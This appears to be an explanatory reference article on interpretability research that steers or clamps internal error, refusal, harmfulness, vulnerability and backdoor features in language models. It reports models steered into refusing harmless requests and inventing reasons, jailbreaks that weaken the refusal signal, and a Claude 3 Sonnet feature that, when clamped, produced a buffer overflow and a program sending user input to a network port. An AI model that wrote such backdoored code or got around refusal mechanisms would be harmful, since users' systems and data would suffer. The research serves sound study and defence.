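# What happens when a language model's internal alarm features are artificially triggered

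## What an alarm feature is and how researchers switch one on

An alarm feature is a pattern of activity inside a language model that grows stronger when something is wrong. The problem may be in the text, such as a bug in a program or a request for help with a crime. It may also be a gap in the model's knowledge, as when a user asks about a person it has no information about, or a disturbance in the model's own processing. "Alarm feature" is an umbrella term, and researchers usually name each feature after what activates it. They can switch one on when nothing is wrong with the input by editing the model's internal numbers as it runs. The model's output is then evidence about whether the feature affects how the model handles real problems. It is also relevant to monitors, systems that read a model's internal activity or its own reports and flag cases for action.

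### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. At each token position it holds a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which carries information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector at any layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher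 can easily intervene by adding another term, which the later layers will process along with the rest.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations, with a concept more strongly present the further the activation vector extends along its direction. A direction that stands for something recognisable is called a feature. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation and list exceptions, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces. They also describe the hypothesis that models represent far more features than their vectors have entries. If that is right, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so pushing the vector along one also nudges it along others.

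### Two ways to find a direction

The simpler method is to subtract one average from another. To find a direction for "this code has a bug", a researcher runs the model on programs with bugs and on matched programs without them, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts the average for the bug-free programs from the average for the buggy ones. This takes little compute, but the researcher must choose the concept in advance, and the direction also reflects any other difference between the groups. If the buggy programs are longer, for example, the direction will partly reflect length.

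A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled groups. It is a separate network that researchers train to break an activation vector x into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from those values:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each d is one feature's direction. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and total feature activity. After training, people or other models name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

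In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Even the largest SAE was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but that SAE had features for only about 60% of them, so failing to find an alarm feature in an SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

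A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input. Researchers can use it to trace how features in one layer feed into features in another.

According to *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), the average difference yields one vector for one behaviour, while an SAE yields a large dictionary of features from which the researcher has to choose. Templeton and colleagues tried both methods on seven concepts, building each difference from only one or two examples. The differences worked about as well as SAE features for two concepts and failed for the other five, including code errors. Using so few examples was a harsh test of the difference method, and Templeton and colleagues accept that it might do as well as SAE features or better with more.

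### Steering and clamping

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

x' = x + αd

The number α sets the strength. Clamping holds the feature at a target value t whatever the input, so the size of the push depends on the feature's current reading a:

x' = x + (t − a)d

For example, let x = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1. To get the reading a of x along d, we multiply matching entries and add the results, so a = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 5 adds (3, 4), which gives x' = (5, 5) and a new reading of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Clamping to t = 7 would do the same here, since t − a = 5. If the reading were already 6, clamping to 7 would add only 1d, whereas steering with α = 5 would raise the reading to 11.

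With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the encoder computes the feature's current value, a. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the part the SAE can rebuild and the leftover error. At every token position, they change one feature's value in the first part, add the error back unchanged and let the later layers run. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds the results, so changing one value from a to t shifts the whole vector by exactly (t − a)d, where d is that feature's direction.

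They measure strength in multiples of the feature's highest value on ordinary text, and mostly work between −10 and 10. Interesting effects usually required values outside the natural range. They suspect this is because a feature normally rises together with related ones, so a feature raised alone has to make up for the absence of the others. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Artificially raising an alarm feature therefore puts the model in a somewhat unnatural state, even at strengths that leave the text readable.

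### Ablation, patching and probes

Ablation removes a component's contribution, or resets it to a baseline value, to see what depends on it. In the example above, setting the reading along d to zero leaves (0.8, −0.6). An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret because other features may carry the same signal. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, gives this as a reason to prefer steering.

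Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. A researcher might record the residual stream while the model reads a buggy program, then insert it at the matching point in a run on the corrected program. If the model then treats the corrected program as faulty, the copied activations carried information that the model uses.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that point in the model, but not that later layers use it.

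### Why a feature that fires may cause nothing

An alarm feature can also be active without affecting the model's output. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could "consistently respond to something, and then have no function". On two prompts that they analysed in full, a feature's activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with how much the output changed when they ablated the feature.

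Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that a feature's association with a task is a poor guide to what ablating the feature does. For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a standard association ranking put first barely changed that probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the second edit was only a quarter of the size. They picked this example after seeing the results, but it fits the broader pattern. Across four pairs of models and sparse autoencoders, association correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 17–35% of cases, while the model's local sensitivity to the edit did so in 91–97%. Their explanation is partly mathematical. Ordinary inputs reveal how a model behaves only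 along the variation that those inputs contain. An intervention can move the activations outside that variation, where the observations are compatible with any response.

Probes can also rely on features that have little effect on the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) sorted the SAE features used by a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by whether the model's True or False answer was also sensitive to them. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the answer flipped up to 27% of the answers. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, but shifted the probe's reading considerably more.

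Triggering an alarm feature where no error exists lets researchers isolate the feature's effect. When a model reads a program with a real bug, the faulty line, the alarm feature and dozens of related features are all present, and any of them could cause a warning in the output. A correct program gives no grounds for a warning, so if the model produces one while researchers clamp the feature to a high value, the intervention caused it.

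Such a result shows that the feature can cause the response when researchers activate it strongly. To test whether it also does so in ordinary use, researchers need to ablate the feature on inputs with real errors and check whether the warnings stop.

### Detectors and writers

Separating the detection of a problem from the production of a response clears up much of the confusion about these features. A detector is a component whose activity tracks whether a problem is present, while a writer is one whose activity pushes the output towards a response such as "Wait", "I can't" or "Yes". One component can be both, and some are neither, such as gate features, which maintain a default response until other features suppress it.

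*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as the detecting half of an SAE and the decoder as the generating half. For each feature, the encoder determines which inputs activate it, and the decoder supplies the direction that steering adds. Training doesn't guarantee that a feature that activates on inputs with a clear meaning will have a matching effect when used for steering.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often features that respond to particular tokens also make the model produce those tokens when amplified. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models and gave each an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens its direction represents. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature makes those represented tokens more likely. Few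 features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. One early feature was active on the word "primary". Steering with it at low and medium strength had no meaningful effect, but at high strength the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

These scores count individual tokens, so they suit a feature for "hair" better than one for "this code has a bug". Features in the middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues looked for their abstract features, scored low on both. This is good reason to expect that some alarm features are detectors with little direct effect on the output, but it doesn't show which ones.

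### What can happen when the alarm is false

Suppose a researcher gives a model a correct function that adds two numbers, asks what it returns, and clamps an error feature high. Six broad outcomes are possible:

- Revision: the model begins to answer, breaks off with something like "Wait", and changes or rechecks its work.
- Refusal: the model declines to answer.
- Confabulation: the model gives a fluent account of a problem that has no basis in the input or in its own state, as when Claude 3 Sonnet invented an error message for working code under a clamped code error feature.
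- Doing the very thing that the feature detects: the model writes a bug of its own.
- Broken text: the output collapses into repetition or nonsense.
- No change: the model gives the sum as usual.

The outcomes overlap, and a single feature can produce several of them as researchers push it harder. "No change" is the most ambiguous. The feature may detect something without influencing the output, but the push may also have been too weak, applied at the wrong layer or position, or ineffective without the other features that normally accompany it.

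### Controls

A striking output under steering means little until researchers know what else could have caused it. Models sometimes report bugs in correct code without any steering. Researchers therefore need to measure the false positive rate, which is the share of problem-free cases in which the unsteered model still reports a problem, and then judge the effect of steering against it.

A second comparison uses pushes of equal size in random directions, because any large push may disturb the model enough to change its answer. In the earlier example, a push of length 5 along (0.8, −0.6) moves x = (2, 1) to (6, −2), but the reading along d is still 2. In a real model, with thousands of entries per vector, almost any random direction is nearly at a right angle to d, so a push along it disturbs the model while barely changing the reading. Suppose a model reports a bug in 8 of 100 correct programs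 normally, in 25 under random pushes and in 30 with the error feature raised. Most of the rise from 8 to 30 would then come from the disturbance. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, random feature sets of matched size flipped only 1% of answers, which makes the 27% stronger evidence that the chosen features caused the flips. They also checked that every altered output was still a valid "True" or "False", so broken text can't explain the flips.

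Researchers also need to test the intervention at several strengths, because a weak setting can miss a real effect and a strong one can produce only nonsense. An effect that grows steadily while the output stays readable is much harder to attribute to chance. Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating the test on reworded prompts and measuring how the intervention affects unrelated behaviour. If an error feature makes a model report bugs in correct code but also find fault with recipes and poems, it may represent criticism in general.

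## Steering experiments on error features

Mistakes suit this kind of experiment because a researcher can add one to a program or a calculation, remove it, and know exactly what changed. An early demonstration, from May 2024, used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

### The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues started with a short Python function that adds two numbers and contains a misspelled variable, "rihgt". One feature in their sparse autoencoder was active almost continuously once the misspelling appeared. It also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme code, but not to typos in English prose. Division by zero and invalid input to a function activated it too. The researchers suspect that many other features represent other kinds of coding error.

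The researchers then gave the model bug-free code and clamped the feature to a large positive value. The model continued with an invented error message that included a real person's name. The message resembled the output of a crashed program more than a reviewer's warning. Raising the feature may have made the model predict the text that normally follows faulty code.

Clamping the feature to a large negative value on code that contained a bug had the opposite effect, and the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. Templeton and colleagues then added ">>>", the marker after which a programmer types a new line of Python, to the end of the prompt. With the feature still clamped low, the model rewrote the code without the bug. They call this last result delicate because it depends on the details of the prompt.

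All three results are single demonstrations. Templeton and colleagues did not report how often the model invents an error across many correct programs, with or without steering. The demonstrations show that the feature can change how the model treats code, but not how reliably.

### An error direction in a small reasoning model

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and they often break off with "Wait" to recheck a step, which gives researchers a visible response to measure. Over one weekend, a researcher looked for an error direction in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1.

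The researcher had the model solve problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions, and cut each solution off at a natural break about halfway through. The researcher then planted an error in a copy of each text by changing only the last number, which gave about 49,000 pairs.

The researcher then compared the model's scores at the final token for words that often open a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually", and kept a pair only if the altered number raised these scores by more than 3 on average. A rise of 3 makes a word about 20 times as likely relative to words whose scores stay the same (e³ ≈ 20). About 21,000 pairs, or 44%, met this threshold. The cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, but other cut-offs led to much the same direction.

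The researcher patched the residual stream from the faulty text into the run on the clean text, one layer at a time, to find where the reaction arises. The reaction built up over many layers and was complete only at the last one, but patching at layer 20 reproduced most of it. The researcher then subtracted the average activations for clean texts from the average for faulty texts at that layer, which gave a single direction. Patching only the component of the activations along this direction still recovered most of the difference in the word scores.

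The pairs used to find this direction include only errors the model was about to react to, taken at the token just before the reaction would start. The direction may therefore combine "there is a mistake here" with "a correction comes next".

The researcher then clamped the direction at layer 20 while the model wrote. The high setting was roughly the average reading on faulty texts and the low setting roughly the average on clean ones, so both were within the range the model reaches without intervention. Templeton and colleagues intervened more strongly, setting features to multiples of their maximum. The model began to correct work that contained no mistake when the direction was high, and carried on past real mistakes when it was low. The effect extended beyond mathematics. In one example, the model did not correct a statement that the capital of France is Tokyo.

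Most of the direction's effect came from changing what the later layers compute, rather than from directly making the word "Wait" more likely. A push at layer 20 can do both because it stays in the residual stream. The direction did point partly towards "Wait" and "But", and when the researcher separated the two routes, the direct one made a noticeable but smaller contribution. Two other results also suggest that the direction does more than promote a word. Patching it at later layers had less effect, whereas a direction that only promoted a word should work about as well there. And when the researcher held the direction low, the model dropped the correction altogether instead of opening it with a different word.

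The direction also behaved like a detector. Its reading rose at the altered number, before any correction could begin, and then faded as the text went on. Among the solutions the model wrote without planted errors, the highest reading the researcher found was on a clear mistake that the model never corrected. This suggests that something later in the model determines whether a strong signal leads to a correction.

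One untested idea is that later MLPs delay a correction until a suitable point, such as the end of a sentence. This would fit the observation that the model interrupted itself in ungrammatical places when the researcher pushed the direction beyond its normal range.

This was a short project on one small model, and its steering results are individual examples rather than measured rates. The researcher did not measure how often the direction is active on correct work or inactive on errors, and reported no comparison with steering along random directions at the same strength.

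### Steering towards correct and incorrect code

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) report rates, which the earlier demonstrations lack. They tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 1,000 basic Python exercises and counted a program as correct if it passed all three tests. Without steering, the model solved 29.9% of the exercises.

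The researchers read the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so a feature at that position cannot be responding to a bug in the model's code. At most, it reflects something about the exercise that makes failure likely.

The steering experiments used one feature that was active much more often on exercises the model went on to solve than on those it failed, and a second, "incorrect" feature with the reverse pattern. Neither feature fully separated solved exercises from failed ones. The "incorrect" feature was active only 20 percentage points more often on failed exercises than on solved ones.

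Steering with the "correct" feature fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. If the model had solved 299 of 1,000 exercises, steering at these rates would repair about 28 of the 701 failures and break about 44 of the 299 successes, leaving 283 solved. Some repairs were still substantial. In one, a function meant to count the characters in a string had returned zero for every character, and the steered version counted them correctly. In the version of the model that Google trained further to follow instructions, the same feature at the same strength fixed 2.93% of incorrect programs.

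Tahimic and Cheng also removed the "correct" direction permanently, by editing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had been right, compared with 19.0% when they removed a control feature that did not distinguish solved exercises from failed ones. The damaged model often wrote comments or nothing instead of code. The feature therefore seems necessary for producing code at all, which is different from representing whether the code is right.

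Raising the "incorrect" feature made the model repeat the token "8". The feature is in the last of the model's 26 layers, and the tokens it makes more likely are mostly variants of "eight". Although it is associated with failure, its effect was to produce a number, which fits the finding by Arad and colleagues that features in late layers mainly promote particular tokens. The steering strength was also extreme. An automatic search had selected 287, compared with 29 for the "correct" feature, and at 287 even the control feature reduced the output to nonsense. Removing the "incorrect" direction fixed only 2.2% of wrong programs, compared with 5.5% for removing the control feature.

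A different feature, in layer 19, best predicted failure. It flagged nearly all the failing programs, but also many working ones. Tahimic and Cheng never steered with this feature, so the repeated "8" is not evidence of what amplifying it would do.

### Directions that trigger backtracking

Reasoning models backtrack when they abandon one line of working and try another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) looked for what precedes backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by further training Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning texts, so the researchers could compare the model before and after it learned to backtrack.

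Researchers used GPT-4o to mark where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 solutions. They then ran both models on those solutions and computed a direction from each by subtracting average activations. The directions that worked best came from layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the preceding sentence.

Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. It worked about as well as the reasoning model's own direction, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Neither direction caused any backtracking in the base model. The base model already represented whatever the direction stands for, but it apparently lacked the later processing that turns this into backtracking. Missing processing of this kind is one possible reason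 why raising an alarm feature can have no effect.

The layer-10 direction caused backtracking without directly raising the scores of "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did raise those scores directly, but they were worse at causing backtracking. Here too, the effect depended on how later layers processed the added direction.

The direction was a poor detector of backtracking. It was present through much of the text, and Ward and colleagues found cases where the model backtracked without it and others where it was present but the model didn't backtrack. Steering with the direction triggered backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones. They suggest that it is one of several signals that together set off backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model, so the finding may not hold for others.

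In their control experiments, adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "Wait" more often, and the text seemed to stay coherent. The backtracking direction had a much larger effect, so noise cannot explain the main result. Still, a model can start rechecking its work after a disturbance that carries no information about errors. The examples of false self-correction in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would be stronger evidence if the researcher had compared them with the effects of random disturbances.

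### Features for checking and features for the word "Wait"

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for checking features by training a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the same distilled Llama model. They listed ten words typical of the model's reasoning, such as "wait" and "maybe", and ranked the features by how much of their activity fell on or near those words. They then inspected the top 200 by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

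None of the 46 features had a close match in an autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues trained on the base model. They concluded that most of these features emerge only with reasoning training, which seems to conflict with the direction that Ward and colleagues found in the same base model. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two groups were searching for different things and an autoencoder can miss concepts that the model represents.

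A harder problem is that a feature active around the word "wait" may simply represent the word. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active, depending on the combination, though some increases were small. Two of the combinations used the autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues, with features chosen by a different method, and 77 and 59 of the 100 features responded.

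Ma and colleagues then used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the features that the inserted words alone did not activate. For each feature, Gemini wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning to try to silence it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, though the standard was deliberately strict and reasoning could still be spread over many features at once. The result shows how a steering experiment on an error feature could mislead. Steering a feature that responds to "Wait" and also makes the model write "Wait" would produce convincing false self-corrections, even though the feature doesn't represent errors.

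One remedy is to choose features by their effect on the output. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first selected features that raise the scores of words typical of a reasoning strategy. For backtracking, these words were "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back". They then steered with each candidate feature and had a language model judge whether the steered text showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered text.

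In two reasoning models, the best backtracking features succeeded in 69–81% of cases. Directly raising the scores of the four words succeeded in only 29–40%, so the features did more than insert vocabulary. Across all the strategies Fang and colleagues tested, 52–61% of the features chosen by their effect on words could steer the model, compared with 27–33% of those chosen by the activity-based score from Galichin and colleagues. As with the code features in Gemma-2-2B, a feature's activity at the right moment was a weak guide to what raising it does.

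### Whether extra checking improves answers

When a false alarm makes a model recheck its work, it might still catch a real mistake. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ReflCtrl* with a direction that separates steps opening with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check" from other steps. They added it only at the start of each new step. Adding it at every token damaged accuracy at much lower strengths, because each altered token affects the ones that follow.

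On two mathematics benchmarks and three reasoning models, the added checking lengthened the working by 33% to 185% and changed accuracy by between −0.31 and +0.92 percentage points. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, ran a similar experiment that also included models without special reasoning training. The table shows results from both groups on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

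| Model | Reasoning training | Accuracy, normal → steered | Average length in tokens, normal → steered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 93.1% → 93.1% | 3,786 → 5,029 | Yan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes | 91.4% → 91.9% | 3,315 → 5,789 | Yan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 86.0% → 86.9% | 4,001 → 6,018 | Yan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Yes | 92.7% → 93.5% | 3,585 → 8,959 | Zhu and colleagues |
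| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Yes | 84.1% → 87.4% | 4,755 → 9,458 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 44.8% → 56.8% | 1,294 → 2,671 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | No | 44.0% → 57.7% | 1,613 → 2,887 | Zhu and colleagues |

Models that already check their work gain little from being steered to check more, while the two models without reasoning training gain 12 to 14 points. Longer answers alone do not explain the larger gains. When Zhu and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B continue by appending "wait" to short answers, it wrote even more, about 4,000 tokens on average, but reached only 46.0%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, steering lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 16.2% to 14.8%.

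The method that Zhu and colleagues used also differs from raising an alarm out of nothing. Their push grows with the current reading along the direction v:

x' = x + α(x · v)v

The formula adds nothing when the reading is zero. Because it only amplifies a signal that is already there, the extra checks may be better placed than those from a constant push. But in DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, accuracy peaked at a strength of α = 0.03 and fell at higher values as the model checked too much.

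Where steering adds checks may also explain why the reasoning models gain so little. Yan and colleagues found that, in the distilled Llama model, the steps just before a natural check show more uncertainty about the next word than other steps. The model already tends to check where it is unsure, whereas steering adds checks whether or not it is unsure. Suppressing checks in QwQ-32B, the largest of their three models, lowered its scores on the mathematics benchmarks by at most 0.5 points, so many of its natural checks were redundant too. The distilled Llama model lost up to 3.8 points. Its losses were largest on problems it normally solved 50–80% of the time, a group of only 41 problems, and close to zero on the hardest ones.

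These are net figures, so unchanged accuracy could mean that steering changed hardly any answers, or that it corrected some and made as many others wrong.

*Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering towards reflection raised accuracy, but by less than instructing the model to reflect did. Steering away from reflection had a larger effect than steering towards it.

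Results for single features are just as mixed. When Galichin and colleagues amplified each of their 46 features in turn, 9 raised accuracy on MATH-500 by at least half a point, 29 made little difference and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. The best result came on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where one feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems. They had chosen that feature from the 46 for its earlier results. The model's reasoning was slightly shorter with steering than without, so longer checking cannot explain the gain. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with three features that had looked related to reasoning. One left accuracy on AIME problems unchanged at 26.7%, and the other two lowered it to 20.0% and 10.0%. All three lowered accuracy on GPQA.

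Steering looks most useful when the model has already given a wrong answer. Fang and colleagues collected such answers, appended "wait" and steered the reasoning that followed. A separately trained component chose among five strategies for each problem, one of which was backtracking. In the distilled Llama model, this corrected 33% of the wrong answers on MATH-500, compared with 21% for appending "wait" alone. On harder benchmarks the correction rates were 6–14%, and the average advantage over "wait" alone was about 7 percentage points.

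Every answer in that experiment was already wrong, so steering could not break a correct one. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, and steering all of them would also disturb the correct ones, where Tahimic and Cheng saw most of the damage. They propose steering only when the predictor feature indicates a likely failure. They did not test this, and it would work only if the feature distinguished failing programs from working ones.

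## Steering experiments on danger and refusal features

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) induced such refusals by adding one direction to the activations.

### The refusal direction

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's instruction and the model's answer. Each difference is a candidate direction, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate prompts while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

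They then added this direction, r, at every token position in the layer it came from. Because r is the difference between two averages, adding it once moves a typical harmless request to roughly where a typical harmful one lies. The change is therefore about as large as one that occurs naturally, whereas Templeton and colleagues set features to multiples of their maximum activation.

The models seldom refused any of 100 harmless test instructions without steering, but adding r made them refuse. Asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B declined, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". They note that this does not check whether the rest of the answer makes sense.

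The harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused, so the direction could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. The yoga answer is consistent with any of these. The model may have refused because it treated yoga as dangerous, or it may have started a refusal and then made up a reason to complete it.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by using cases where models mistakenly accept harmful instructions or refuse harmless ones.

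The researchers tested models from the Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting tokens after the instruction. At each position, they found the centre of the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and the centre for harmless ones that it accepted. They then checked which centre was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, meaning harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused.

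At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, even when the model went on to accept a harmful instruction or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped instead by whether the model was about to refuse.

This gave two directions. The harmfulness direction runs from harmless to harmful instructions at the first position, and the refusal direction runs from accepted to refused instructions at the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. Arditi's group took its direction from the formatting tokens, which suggests that this direction mostly captured refusal.

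Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Counting refusals therefore cannot show which of the two a researcher has raised.

### The reply inversion task

To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues needed a question whose correct answer is "yes" when a request is harmful. In their reply inversion task, they described what a user wanted, asked the model "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told it to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise.

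If the model is asked whether a request for help making a cake is harmful, the correct answer is "No". Steering along a direction that makes the model treat the request as harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along one that only makes it reply negatively should leave the answer as "No". Both directions make the model refuse an ordinary request, but here they should produce opposite answers. The table shows the answers for two sample requests.

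| What the user wants to make | Direction added | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A cake | None | No |
| A cake | Harmfulness | Certainly |
| A cake | Refusal | No |
| A bomb | None | Certainly |
| A bomb | Refusal | No |

The unchanged "No" for the cake request is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because steering that had no effect would give the same result. The bomb request is more informative because steering along the refusal direction changed the model's correct "Certainly" to "No". A direction that represented harmfulness would not make the model deny that the request could cause harm.

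Together, the two experiments are stronger evidence than either alone that the harmfulness direction does not simply promote negative words or positive ones. It led the model to refuse ordinary requests but to answer "Certainly" in the inversion task. Its effect depended on what the question asked, as one would expect if later layers use it as information about the request.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the researchers had posted a summary, questioned whether a "No" in this task counts as a refusal, since refusing would mean declining to answer the question. If it doesn't count, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all. The commenter accepted that the contrast between the two directions still held.

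The paper's first author, Jiachen Zhao, confirmed that the reported "refusal rate" for the task was the rate of "No" answers, since the prompt allowed only two one-word answers. He described the direction's effect as shallow because it directly elicits words the model has learned to use when refusing. When the commenter asked what would happen without this restriction, Zhao replied that the outputs can be mixed, and that the model may ignore the question and decline or may still answer with something like "No".

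The objection is mainly to the name "refusal". "Negative reply" better describes the evidence from the inversion task, and it is still unclear whether models have a separate, more abstract representation of declining to answer. In this reference's terms, the refusal direction is mostly a writer, while the harmfulness direction is closer to a detector, although it also influences the response. This makes the second reading of the yoga answer more plausible, because once a model has begun with "I am unable", citing a danger is a natural way to finish the sentence.

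Zhao and colleagues also found that the two signals can differ without steering. On some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal remained strong. They used the harmfulness signal to build a classifier for unsafe requests. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that the model more reliably refuses requests it recognises as harmful.

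### More than one way to refuse

A cosine similarity of 0.1 does not establish that two directions work independently. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) showed that directions at right angles can still affect each other when researchers intervene on them, because later layers process their sum non-linearly. The inversion task is therefore better evidence of separate roles than the angle is. Wollschläger and colleagues also found several refusal directions that do work independently, which revises the 2024 account of a single refusal direction.

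*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of requests that the model lacks the information to answer. Adding the direction for either type generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have accepted. The effect was largest in Llama models, moderate in Qwen models and smaller in Gemma models. The choice of direction also influenced the reason the model gave, so a steered model can explain its refusal with a reason that has no basis in the request.

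### The security-vulnerability feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The sparse autoencoder that contained Claude 3 Sonnet's code error feature also contained a feature for security vulnerabilities, which was active on insecure code and even on images of people getting past security measures. When Templeton and colleagues clamped this feature to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a C program that had a buffer overflow and did not release memory it had reserved. Without steering, the model made neither mistake.

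The overflow came from miscounting by one byte. C stores the word "hello" as five letters followed by a zero byte that marks the end. strlen returns 5, but strcpy copies all six bytes. If a program reserves only as many bytes as strlen returns, the last byte lands outside the reserved memory, where it can corrupt other data.

A feature for backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, had a similar effect. Clamping it high led the model to write a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it, with a variable named "socket_backdoor".

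The model probably wrote insecure code because it predicts what normally comes next, and insecure code is usually followed by more insecure code. The same explanation fits the invented error message. For the feature to act as an alarm and make the model more cautious, later layers would also have to connect its signal to a warning or a refusal.

Claude 3 Sonnet does seem to make this connection for some dangers. When asked for instructions to make methamphetamine, the model began its answer with "I cannot". A general harm feature had the largest estimated effect of any feature on the word "cannot". That feature was active on a user's request, whereas the vulnerability feature changed code the model was writing. The two cases suggest that the same kind of signal can make the model act cautiously or produce the danger itself, depending on what it is doing.

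### One feature, two opposite effects

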